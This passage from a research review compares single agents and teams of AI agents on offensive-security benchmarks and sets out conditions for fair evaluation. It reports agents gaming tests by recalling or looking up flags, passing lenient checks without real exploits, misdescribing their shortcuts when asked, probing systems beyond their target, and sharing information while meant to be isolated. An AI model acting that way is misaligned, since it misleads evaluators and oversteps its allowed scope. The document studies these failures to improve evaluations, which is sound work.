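The experiment would need far more targets than the 14 in HPTSA or the 20 in David and Gervais's study. If the two designs got different results on a fifth of the tasks and the planner's true success rate were 10 percentage points higher, a paired test would need about 150 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running those tasks for all three curves, with a limit of $20 per task, would cost at most $9,000 in model usage.

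## Which tasks reward teamwork, and whether stronger models need it

Even a well-matched experiment would answer the question only for the targets and model it tested. Some researchers expect teams to do better than single agents on targets with many places to search, and worse on attacks whose steps depend closely on one another. Some also expect better models to make teams unnecessary. The evidence suggests that long attacks need better planning, but a single agent can do it. There is too little evidence to say whether a team's lead shrinks or grows as models improve.

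### Breadth and depth

A target is broad when an agent has many places to look, either because there are many hosts or possible flaws or because there is no source code to narrow the search. Dividing the work suits broad targets because agents can search most of those places separately. The reduction in tokens from short contexts, which helped CTFSOLVER, also grows with the number of places. If each of 40 web services took 50 rounds and each round added 1,000 tokens, one continuous context would process about 2 billion tokens, and 40 separate contexts about 51 million. Compaction and caching would shrink the difference, but a single agent attacking one service would still carry irrelevant notes on the other 39.

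A target is deep when each step of the attack depends on details from earlier steps. Splitting such an attack among agents adds handovers, and each handover can lose details. If each one kept all the important details 95% of the time, all of them would survive ten handovers only about 60% of the time. A single agent avoids these losses until its context fills up, so the case for using one is strongest when the attack is intricate but fairly short.

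A task doesn't need a planner just because it has many parts. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, describe an agent they tried out on a university competition for beginners. It downloaded every challenge, started a separate solver for each and solved 20 in under ten minutes. When challenges are unrelated, a script that starts one agent for each should do about as well as a team.

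Coordination should matter more when a discovery in one place helps in another, such as when a password found on one machine unlocks the next. Coordination could also help direct effort across a broad target. An undated draft post by Irregular reports that agents given a broad set of websites to attack and no defined starting point spent 2 to 2.5 times as much per success as agents given one challenge at a time. The agents with the broad set jumped between sites and seldom followed a promising lead far. The draft is weak evidence, but it suggests two possible remedies, a different agent design or a better model.

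### Forty web services at once

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests how agents cope with many targets at once. It runs 40 web challenges from six sources on one virtual machine. The agents get no list of targets or hints about the flaws, so they have to find the services, choose which to attack and decide when to give up.

The benchmark comes with a reference team of agents. A reconnaissance agent lists the services, and the scaffold then works on several at once. Short-lived agents, each with a small budget, take turns on each service. A supervisor summarises what earlier agents tried and writes the next agent's task. After three agents fail, a critic can interrupt the current agent and suggest a change of direction. The scaffold abandons a service if several agents in a row find nothing serious.

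The team found 11 correct flags with Gemini 3 Pro, eight with DeepSeek V4 Pro, seven each with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and five each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3.5. Rani and colleagues did not test an agent working alone, so these scores can't show whether the team helped.

The number of agents that worked on each service is more informative. In a separate experiment, Rani and colleagues varied each agent's budget and the maximum number of agents per service. The counts of services and agents below follow from the averages they report.

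| Model | Budget per agent | Most agents per service | Services solved, of 40 (derived) | Agents used on solved services (derived) | Agents used on unsolved services (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $0.15 | 10 | 25 | 30 | 122 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.30 | 7 | 22 | 27 | 78 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.00 | 4 | 24 | 29 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.15 | 10 | 10 | 17 | 279 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.30 | 7 | 10 | 19 | 154 |
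| Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.00 | 4 | 15 | 24 | 95 |

In the first setting, GPT-5.2 used 30 agents on the 25 services it solved, so at least 20 of those services must have taken only one agent each. Most of the team's success with this model therefore came from agents working alone, without a handover. Opus needed more agents per solved service, so handovers may have helped it more.

These counts don't match the main results, in which GPT-5.2 found only seven correct flags. "Solved" must either have a looser meaning in this experiment or refer to different runs. The table is therefore better evidence of how the team spent its effort than of how often it succeeded.

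Rani and colleagues conclude that the extra agents were mostly a response to uncertainty and seldom turned a failing attempt into a success. But the scaffold adds agents only after earlier ones have failed, so hard services would get more agents even if the extra ones were useful. The budget comparison doesn't show whether extra agents help either. Opus solved more services with four $1.00 agents than with ten $0.15 agents, but it could also spend up to $4.00 per service instead of $1.50.

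In one example, the handovers between agents mattered. The first agent suspected a flaw, the second confirmed it, and the next three learned how the application filtered its input. The critic then suggested something the agents had not tried, and the sixth agent solved the challenge. Rani and colleagues write that no agent could have done this alone on its reduced budget. But the six agents cost $4.05 in total, and a single agent allowed to spend that much might also have succeeded.

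The team did less well when an attack had to span more than one service. Rani and colleagues added two challenges in which the agents had to break into a public service and use it to reach a hidden one. Of the five flags in these challenges, the team found two when it ran on Opus or Gemini and one when it ran on any of the other models. The team's design may be partly responsible, because each agent's instructions restrict it to one address. Dividing the work by service suits separate challenges but makes it harder to follow an attack from one service to the next.

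### Better tools for short attacks, better planning for long ones

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how failures change with the length of an attack. The researchers ran five existing systems on the 104 XBOW web challenges, 13 vulnerable machines and GOAD, a simulated Windows network with five hosts. XBOW challenges usually take one to three steps, while a successful attack on GOAD takes five to ten.

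They then examined 200 failed runs. In 42% of them, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool or some knowledge, or got a command wrong. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but managed the attack badly. Some agents forgot passwords they had found, some committed too early to one line of attack, and others kept exploring without ever attacking. Better tools resolved 68% of the failures on XBOW, but 79% of the failures on GOAD persisted regardless of the tools used.

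Deng and colleagues used a single agent to tackle bad management of the attack, which a planner with specialists is supposed to prevent. Their system, PentestGPT-v2, has 38 security tools and a memory outside the model's context. Its planner organises the possible attacks as a tree. For each branch, it estimates how many steps remain, how strong the evidence is, how full the context is and how often similar attempts have worked. It uses these estimates to choose which branch to try next and to drop branches that look too difficult.

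The planner is part of one agent and does not direct a team. Adding the difficulty estimates reduced the rate of planning failures from 58% to 27% and left the rate of tool failures unchanged. With Claude Opus 4.5, PentestGPT-v2 solved up to 91% of the XBOW challenges, compared with 61% for the best older system. It broke into four of the five GOAD hosts, while no older system broke into more than two. In the ablations, the tools contributed most on short tasks, and planning and memory produced the gains on long ones.

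Three of the five older systems were teams, so here a single agent with good planning beat several teams with weaker planning. The study shows that a planner's benefit on long attacks can come from its judgement about where to focus effort, even without separate agents to carry out its plans. It doesn't show that a single agent is the best design for a long attack, because a team with the same tools, memory and difficulty estimates might do better. GOAD also has only five hosts, so a lead of two hosts is weak evidence about larger networks.

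### Do the designs converge as models improve?

Deng and colleagues also argue that many features of older systems were workarounds for weak models. Developers separated roles because models struggled to follow long instructions, and added summarisers because context windows were short. These features should matter less as models improve. To test this, Deng and colleagues ran the same five systems on several models, including GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5, and kept the best of three trials each time.

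| System | Design | XBOW, GPT-4o | XBOW, GPT-5 | Machines, of 13 (GPT-4o, then GPT-5) | GOAD hosts, of 5 (GPT-4o, then GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | Assistant to a human tester | 27% | 42% | 5, 7 | 0, 1 |
| AutoPT | Single agent | 28% | 40% | 4, 7 | 0, 1 |
| PentestAgent | Team | 34% | 49% | 6, 7 | 0, 1 |
| VulnBot | Team | 39% | 45% | 6, 8 | 0, 1 |
| Cochise | Team for Windows networks | 34% | 43% | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |

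They report that the gaps between systems shrank by more than half, but their figures show less convergence. On XBOW, the range between the best and worst systems fell from 12 percentage points to nine. As a share of the lowest score, it fell from 44% to 22.5%, a drop of just under half, partly because the lowest score rose. On the 13 machines, they say the range narrowed from two machines to one, but that leaves out Cochise, which stayed at four machines while the others improved. With Cochise included, the range grew from two machines to four.

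On XBOW, the three teams led AutoPT by an average of 7.7 points with GPT-4o and 5.7 points with GPT-5. With 104 tasks, that two-point drop could easily be chance, so these results don't clearly show that the teams' lead shrinks with a stronger model.

AutoPT was also a weak baseline. Counting Codex and MAPTA's coordinator, single agents running GPT-5 scored between 40% and 77% on this benchmark. Differences in reasoning effort and budget may explain some of that range, but such a wide range makes it hard to conclude that a better model had made the scaffold unimportant. The five older systems' scores may have converged because they were all well below what GPT-5 could do.

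Longer contexts are a more plausible reason to expect teams to help less. Macaulay and colleagues write that the first widely used models had contexts of about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, and that some models approached a million by early 2026. Competition players noticed a jump in performance around January and February 2026, which the researchers link more closely to longer contexts than to any one model release. But their evidence is three interviews, public discussions and their own experience, and models were improving in other ways at the same time.

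### Zero Energy

The jump between models is much larger on AISI's Zero Energy range, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no planted attack path.

In December 2026, AISI reported results for three OpenAI models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed in every run.

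Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several limits of the test. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The range had automated defences but no security staff to notice an attack and respond. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no login details, they effectively started as an attacker with a foothold. AISI plans to test break-ins from outside separately in the next version.

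These limits matter for judging the danger to real companies, but they don't explain why only two of the three models succeeded, because they applied to all three. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

The Zero Energy result can't yet be counted as evidence for either single agents or teams. The models worked without human help, but a team of agents can do that too, and neither the abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) nor Thesis9's account describes the scaffold or the token limit. If AISI used one context with a simple set of tools, the result would be strong evidence that a single agent can handle a small network. If the models could start sub-agents, it might be evidence for teams.

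A team also can't improve on a perfect score, except by being faster or cheaper, although 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. Running the older GPT-5.6 Sol as a team would be more informative. If that team solved the range, part of the apparent difference between model generations would be due to scaffolds.

### Why might the older model have failed?

A team can help a model that loses track of a long attack, but it can't do much for one that lacks a necessary skill. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* points out that AISI's ranges don't separate these two kinds of failure. It also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, so the model can keep a long attack going when it has a planted path to follow.

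On shorter tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol was not far behind GPT-6 Astra. Irregular measured average success rates of 94% for Sol and 100% for Astra in network attack simulation, and 85% and 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation. Small gaps like these can add up over a long attack. A model that got each of 20 steps right 85% of the time, and could not retry, would finish only 4% of the time, compared with 82% if it got each step right 99% of the time. A planner that detected failed steps and ordered retries could make up for much of that difference.

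Other evidence suggests that the older model lacked a skill. AISI reports that both Astra models did original security research on the range, forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. A planner can ask for an experiment, but its agents must be able to design and run it. If this ability made the difference, a team of GPT-5.6 Sol agents would probably have failed too.

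### Do better models replace teams or improve them?

A stronger model might need less help from a team, but it might also write clearer instructions, choose better specialists and return more useful reports. The results of HPTSA with open models and of D-CIPHER with a smaller executor support part of this second idea, as does the fact that XBow-Comp used its sub-agent only with the stronger model. These findings suggest that a team needs capable members, but they don't show that its lead over a single agent grows as those members improve.

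Let T be the success rate of the team and S that of the single agent. The change in the team's lead from an old model to a new one is

(T_new − S_new) − (T_old − S_old).

If stronger models make teams unnecessary, the advantage of teams over single agents should shrink as models improve, whereas it should grow if stronger models make teams relatively better. In Deng and colleagues' XBOW results, the three teams' average score relative to AutoPT fell by 2.0 percentage points from GPT-4o to GPT-5. In the D-CIPHER ablation, the planner added 5.0 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.5 with GPT-4o, so the model that did better alone gained 3.5 points more. However, those two models come from different companies and are not successive generations. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

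Both ideas could also be right for different tasks. A model that is too weak for a task fails with or without a team, and one that is strong enough succeeds alone. A team would then help most on tasks where the model has the necessary skills but uses them unreliably, and better models would shift the need for teams to harder tasks. This seems the most plausible account, but it is a guess that fits the evidence, and no experiment has shown it.

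### Does the scaffold matter more than the model generation?

There is decent evidence that a better scaffold can improve results on short web tasks more than a new model can, so a poor scaffold could hide a large part of what a model can do. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 raised the five older systems' XBOW scores by 6 to 15 percentage points. With Claude Opus 4.5, switching from the best of the older systems to PentestGPT-v2 raised the score by 30 points. Incalmo's lead over the shell agent, with the same model running both, was even larger.

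The Zero Energy results, by contrast, suggest that a stronger model can matter more than a scaffold. If AISI gave all three models the same scaffold, switching to a newer model turned consistent failure into consistent success, a larger effect than any scaffold had in the XBOW comparisons. The two results are compatible because a scaffold adds a lot when it supplies tools or planning that the model lacks, and less when a task depends on research that only the stronger model can do. How much a scaffold adds to a given task also changes with the model, because a model that can repair or build its own tools depends less on its developers to provide them.

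Some gains from scaffolds last longer than others. Cochise, whose tools encode specialist knowledge of Windows networks, broke into more GOAD hosts than any of the other four older systems with each of the four models that Deng and colleagues tried. But this may be due more to its specialist tools than to its team of agents, so a large effect from a scaffold is not in itself a reason to add agents.

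### The same designs on successive models

To find out how the value of a team changes, researchers would have to run the same single agent and the same team on several generations of models. They should also test a single agent with a planner and structured memory, like PentestGPT-v2, to separate the value of planning from the value of more agents. The tasks should include both broad, unrelated targets and long attacks whose steps depend on each other. That would show whether a new model removes the need for a team for both kinds of task or only one.

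If the designs stay the same, a team's instructions may suit an old model but hold back a new one, as may have happened when o3 copied commands from HPTSA's documents. Researchers could test each design unchanged, then again after spending equal effort adapting each one to the new model. If the team kept its lead only after being adapted, its original instructions would be out of date, but teamwork would still be useful.

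The tasks also need to leave room for improvement. Zero Energy is too easy for both Astra models and was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol in the form AISI tested. Irregular's evasion tasks are closer to the right difficulty, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%.

Detecting a change in the team's lead from one model to another takes about twice as many tasks as detecting the lead itself, because the result combines the uncertainty from both models. Under the assumptions that made about 150 tasks enough to detect a 10-point lead, researchers would need about 300 to detect a 10-point change in it. At the median costs on Zero Energy, running three designs once on each of 300 long ranges would cost about $540,000 with the two Astra models, and someone would first have to build the ranges. Researchers could more realistically use shorter tasks and add a few long ranges to check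 whether the pattern holds.

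## What counts as a success and what makes a comparison fair

All of these comparisons count successes, but a test can record a success when the agent has exploited nothing. The agent may find an unprotected flag, look up a published solution or pass an automatic check in a way the evaluators did not intend. Nobody has measured whether teams succeed in these ways more often than single agents. They probably do when the check is lenient, because a team usually submits more candidate exploits.

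### How agents obtain flags

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 capture-the-flag challenges. Language models labelled each step, and the researchers checked where the flag first appeared and whether an attack on the target had come before it. Security researchers who rechecked 92 cases without seeing the verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts of a genuine solve and 86.7% of the verdicts that a flag had appeared without an attack.

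The agents recovered 1,056 flags, and the logs showed an attack behind 72.9% of them. This share ranged from 62% to 87% across benchmarks. For another 10.9%, the agent worked out the flag by reasoning alone, and a person confirmed the derivation. The other 16.2% had neither a logged attack nor a confirmed derivation. Most of these flags (151) were exposed in the test environment, and agents recalled or looked up only 17.

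In one of these cases, the agent could not download the file it needed, so it called the challenge "well-known" and gave the flag from memory. In another, the agent could not reach its target and found the organisers' solution online.

Agents probably look up solutions more often when they have a search tool. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) gave an existing agent web search. Milner and colleagues report that the agent's score rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, and that several of its flags came from public solutions.

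Counting only the flags with an attack behind them lowered each model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points and changed the ranking of the models. The paper gives these figures as per cent, but only percentage points fit its counts. This standard is strict because it gives no credit for sound reasoning. It is also hard to apply to very easy challenges, where even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut.

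All 1,435 attempts ran in D-CIPHER, the system with a planner and executors, so we can't tell from the study whether a single agent would have taken fewer shortcuts. The correction varied much more by benchmark than by model. Two designs tested on the same challenges might therefore have similarly inflated scores, but a team that searches more places could also come across more exposed flags. Cybench had the largest unsupported share, at 31.0%. One exposed flag could account for ARTEMIS's one-task lead over CyAgent on that benchmark, and for D-CIPHER's over EnIGMA.

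Evaluators can't use a quick keyword filter to separate flags recovered through an attack from flags recovered without one. Milner and colleagues searched for suspicious keywords in the command that produced each flag, and the search matched 28.2% of the genuine recoveries and 29.0% of the unsupported ones. Removing bad challenges would not be enough either, because 40.3% of the challenges that at least one model solved had both kinds of recovery.

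### Checks that accept the wrong thing

Benchmarks based on real software often check for an effect on the target, such as a new file or a crashed server. In late 2025, CAISI reported that several models had caused the required effect on its version of CVE-Bench without using the intended vulnerability. One agent was supposed to trigger a flaw that would make a server hang, but it overwhelmed the server with data instead.

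The benchmark's developers found similar problems. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe a task in which the agent had to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The check accepted contact from any source, so agents passed by contacting the server themselves. Fixing this lowered success rates by up to 10%. The developers also corrected two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success.

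These changes mean that scores from different versions aren't comparable. According to *CyberEvolver*, version 2.1.0 also stopped counting an arbitrary file upload as a success and required the agent to run code on the target. A team tested on the old version and a single agent tested on the new one would be held to different standards. The problem extends beyond security. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) audited ten widely used agent benchmarks and found relative errors of up to 100% in estimates of agents' performance.

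Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is not a reliable way to detect cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model AISI tested for cheating sometimes attempted a disallowed shortcut in cyber tests. When asked, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results.

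Agents take some shortcuts because the rules are unclear. CAISI found that it had never told models not to look up Cybench solutions online, and has since rewritten its instructions. In a team, every agent also has to be told the rules, and a planner that writes its specialists' instructions may omit a rule.

### Why extra submissions gain from a lenient check

Suppose a check wrongly accepts 5% of exploits that don't work. On a task that neither design can solve, a single agent that submits one candidate will appear to succeed 5% of the time. A team that submits ten independent candidates will appear to succeed 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10), although it is no better at exploitation.

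The same thing happens on tasks that the agents can sometimes solve. Let p be the chance that a candidate works, and f the chance that the check accepts one that doesn't. If the check accepts every working candidate, the chance that any one candidate passes is

s = p + f(1 − p).

If the run ends at the first accepted candidate, up to N submissions give

reported success = 1 − (1 − s)^N

true success = (p/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

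*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a more general version of this formula. The fraction p/s is the share of accepted candidates that work. It doesn't depend on N, so submitting more candidates can never raise the team's true success above it. The table uses f = 5%.

| Chance that a candidate works | Submissions | Reported success | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 24% | 20% |
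| 20% | 10 | 94% | 78% |
| 2% | 1 | 7% | 2% |
| 2% | 10 | 51% | 15% |
| 0% | 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 0% | 10 | 40% | 0% |

The inflation is worst on hard tasks, where extra attempts also add most of their successes. Experiments outside security fit this pattern. In mathematics, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that answers accepted only after many attempts were more often false. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied coding tasks with incomplete tests. When they penalized each wrong solution that passed the tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

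How much a team can gain from extra guesses depends on how easily a guess can pass the check. CAISI found that agents often tried to guess Cybench flags but never succeeded, so extra guesses are unlikely to help a team on that benchmark. A team can also have a validator that rejects bad candidates before the team submits them, which would reduce its advantage from a lenient check.

The validator has to test the exploit, because agreement between agents is weak evidence that it works. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. In one case in *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents, some of them assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, but one practical test showed that it did not exist.

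### Counting false positives in open-ended tests

When a target has many flaws, the number an agent reports is a poor measure of its performance unless evaluators also count the false reports. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) makes this point about vulnerability detection, where an agent may find more flaws by raising more warnings. False reports also take up people's time. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, closed their bug bounty programme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

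Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, propose scoring such tests by comparing an agent's reports with a list of known vulnerabilities and crediting each vulnerability only once. They then calculate precision, the share of reports that are correct, and recall, the share of known vulnerabilities that the agent found. Experts periodically review unmatched reports, because some may describe real flaws missing from the list.

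The researchers, most of whom work at the security firm Ethiack, ran each system three times on three applications with 108 known vulnerabilities and pooled its findings. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, pooling nearly doubled the recall of one system, Strix, and left it fairly precise. Another system, PentAGI, accumulated so many false reports with the same model that its pooled score, on a measure that favours precision, fell below its average for a single run. Extra attempts can therefore make a system's output less useful even as it finds more real flaws.

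Crediting each flaw once also requires a rule about what counts as one flaw. ARTEMIS's lead over Codex depended on such a rule.

### Partial credit for unfinished attacks

Pass-or-fail scores can't distinguish between two designs that both fail. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepRed, a benchmark that gives credit for progress. It has ten challenges, each on its own virtual machine. The researchers took checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining a first foothold, from public solutions and scored agents by the share they reached.

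In preliminary tests, no agent took full control of any of the ten machines, so pass-or-fail scoring could not have ranked the agents. With partial credit, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, averaged 35%, the next best 22% and the weakest 5%. These figures are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do, because the researchers excluded expensive models and limited each run to 60 steps.

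Partial credit could help show where a team outperforms a single agent. If the team reaches more early checkpoints but no more late ones, its advantage is probably in searching rather than exploiting. Its average score would still be higher, so evaluators should report progress by stage and keep full solves separate. They also need checkpoints for each workable route. Every DeepRed challenge has only one route, but on a more open target, a team that found a different route could get no credit for its progress.

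DeepRed uses one language model to summarise each log and another to decide from the summary which checkpoints the agent reached. The best pair of models agreed with human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.72 against 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With one of the three summarising models, every judge did worse than chance. Evaluators would need to repeat this validation for teams, because a team's log is spread over several contexts and a summary may omit which agent found what.

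### What changing the settings did

If small changes in set-up had a large effect on scores, researchers could easily mistake the resulting differences for an effect of teamwork. Seah and colleagues tested several such changes on Cybench and InterCode. The choice of benchmark affected scores most. With the standard instructions, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on InterCode and 10.5% on Cybench.

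Rewording the instructions in two alternative prompts lowered Model E's success rate on InterCode by about five percentage points, as much as the planner added in D-CIPHER's more favourable ablation. The effects of rewording were not statistically significant, but the comparison covered only two models and two alternative prompts, and its intervals were wide, so it can't rule out effects of this size.

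Removing a tool had a clearer effect on token use than on success. When Model E and Model F lost their Python tool, they ran Python through the command line instead. Token use on InterCode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. A single agent without the team's tools might therefore solve as many tasks but look much less efficient, or run out of money if given the same budget as the team.

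The researchers also varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. One model did worse at high temperatures, and the other barely changed. The sensitive model is Model E in the detailed results but Model F in the list of key findings. On InterCode, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 more than doubled the variety of Model E's tool calls, but its average score fell by 39%, so trying more varied approaches does not always help.

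Faults in the tests were another source of error. On InterCode, a keyword search found signs of environment problems, such as missing files, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Faults like these may penalise an agent that gives up early more than a team whose planner orders a retry, so evaluators should fix them before comparing designs.

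### The conditions of a fair comparison

Each condition in the table rules out a different explanation for a team's lead.

| Condition | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Same model, tools and documents | Crediting teamwork for better equipment, such as the attack documents and sqlmap in HPTSA |
| Same spending, including the planner's tokens and failed runs | Crediting coordination for extra attempts |
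| A single agent tuned with as much effort as the team | Beating only a weak baseline, as Incalmo did with the shell agent |
| Same number of submissions to the same check | Counting lucky passes as skill |
| Repeated runs of each design on each task | Mistaking one good run for a real advantage, a risk with ARTEMIS |
| Intervals computed over tasks | Treating five runs on one website as five independent tests |
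| Isolated runs | Crediting one agent with what others discovered |

Equal spending doesn't make a comparison fair if the limit is too low to reveal what either design can do. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that low-budget evaluations may lead developers and policymakers to underestimate models.

The limit on submissions should apply only to the check that decides the score. Agents can still test ideas against the target as often as their budget allows, since experimenting is part of the task. If a design needs several submissions, evaluators can give the single agent the same number and report how many false submissions each design made.

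Repeated runs and intervals over tasks deal with different kinds of chance. Let T be the number of tasks and k the number of runs on each. The variance of the average success rate is

B/T + W/(Tk),

where B measures how much tasks differ in difficulty and W how much results vary between runs on the same task. More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose the average success rate is 50%, B and W are both 0.125, and there are 40 tasks. The standard error is 6.1 percentage points with five runs per task and 5.9 with ten. Using 80 tasks with five runs each costs the same as ten runs on 40 tasks but lowers the error to 4.3 points. Seah and colleagues likewise found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

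Repeated runs on the same task are not independent, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent is usually too narrow. Evaluators should calculate the difference between the team and the single agent on each task, then compute the interval from those differences. This also removes much of the variation caused by task difficulty. Conde and colleagues recommend a significance test on repeated runs and a measure of effect size. These can show whether two systems differ on the targets tested, but three applications are too few to show which system would do better on others.

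Starting each agent in a new context is not enough to isolate it. DeepRed also restores the attacking machine from a clean copy and resets the target after each run, so the next agent can't use leftover files or passwords. Even so, one agent kept working after its target had shut down and probed other systems on the local network until the researchers stopped it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a 2026 incident in which test agents that were meant to be isolated shared information. A score reported for a single agent may therefore reflect the work of several.

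## How evaluators can choose which team designs to test

Which team designs evaluators should test depends on what they need the result for. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the most it can do. Officials planning defences may care more about what ordinary attackers would achieve with it. Anyone measuring progress needs results that can be compared across models.

### What the result is for

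Evaluators may want to estimate the most a model can do because developers don't control which scaffolds attackers build, and an underestimate may lead developers to release a model with weak safeguards. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Its list of elicitation techniques includes having several copies of a model criticise or debate each other's answers. Evaluators who want to estimate a model's maximum capability should test several designs, including teams, with large budgets.

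Evaluators can stop testing designs early if a simple one succeeds. One working attack shows that a model has a capability, however the agents were arranged, while a failure may only mean that the evaluators chose the wrong design. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had performed so well in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out the highest risk level in its safety policy. OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for further tests.

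The argument for testing the designs that likely attackers would use is that most of them will never build a specialist team, and defenders need to know which threats will be common. RAND, an American research organisation, had given people chatbots from August 2025 and up to eight hours to solve a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when programs hung.

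Both the model and the scaffold changed between the two studies, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The researchers ran Claude Code themselves, so we can only infer that novices could do the same, though the inference is reasonable given how little the prompts contained. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, so not every run had a clean start. The targets also had no active defenders, which Sperisen and colleagues think future tests should include.

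An evaluator who wants to measure what an unskilled attacker could do should run an unmodified coding agent with a plain prompt, and then give it more tokens, because such an attacker can easily use more. AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on its cyber ranges by up to 59% and took no particular technical skill. Off-the-shelf software can also run teams of agents. OpenAI's tests of Astra, for example, show that its standard Codex software can run dozens of sub-agents. Where ordinary customers can switch on such a feature, evaluators should test it too, because a novice can then have a team without designing one.

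The case for a fixed scaffold is that a trend means little if the test changes along with the models. But a fixed set-up can also distort a trend. AISI tracks the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimate for the best models from roughly two hours to 14. For models released over the past year, it also made the trend about 60% steeper. (A trend 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.)

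If newer models are better at directing other agents, a trend based on single-agent tests will not show that improvement. Evaluators could keep the single-agent series and start a second one with a fixed team design.

### What evaluators reported in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the clearest account of a team of agents in a developer's own tests. A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised the work but were not allowed to contribute ideas. The model ran in the standard version of Codex, with web access and up to 64 sub-agents.

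Astra had a working browser exploit after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the test version lacked some of the security measures in the public release. Adapting the exploit to the public release took another 12 hours. Astra succeeded in the operating-system test within 12 hours.

The card doesn't report the token count, cost or number of runs for these tests, how many of the 64 sub-agents were active, or any run by a single agent. It's therefore unclear whether an attacker with one agent, or with a tenth of the money, could have developed the same exploits. These omissions don't weaken OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had reached the Critical level, because a model can reach that level by developing such exploits for many well-protected systems without human help.

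The card's descriptions of ExploitBench, SRE-Bench and ExploitGym don't give the number of agents, though they include some detail about attempts. On ExploitBench, OpenAI pooled five attempts at each vulnerability and gave credit for every stage that any of them reached. On SRE-Bench, a set of 262 reverse-engineering tasks, Astra solved 99.2% at least once in four attempts, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores on both benchmarks therefore include the benefit of repeated attempts. On ExploitGym, which has 869 exploitation challenges, OpenAI reports success against the number of output tokens, up to a limit.

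Two days before the card appeared, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the browser and operating-system exploits without mentioning sub-agents. Readers could easily have assumed that a single agent produced them.

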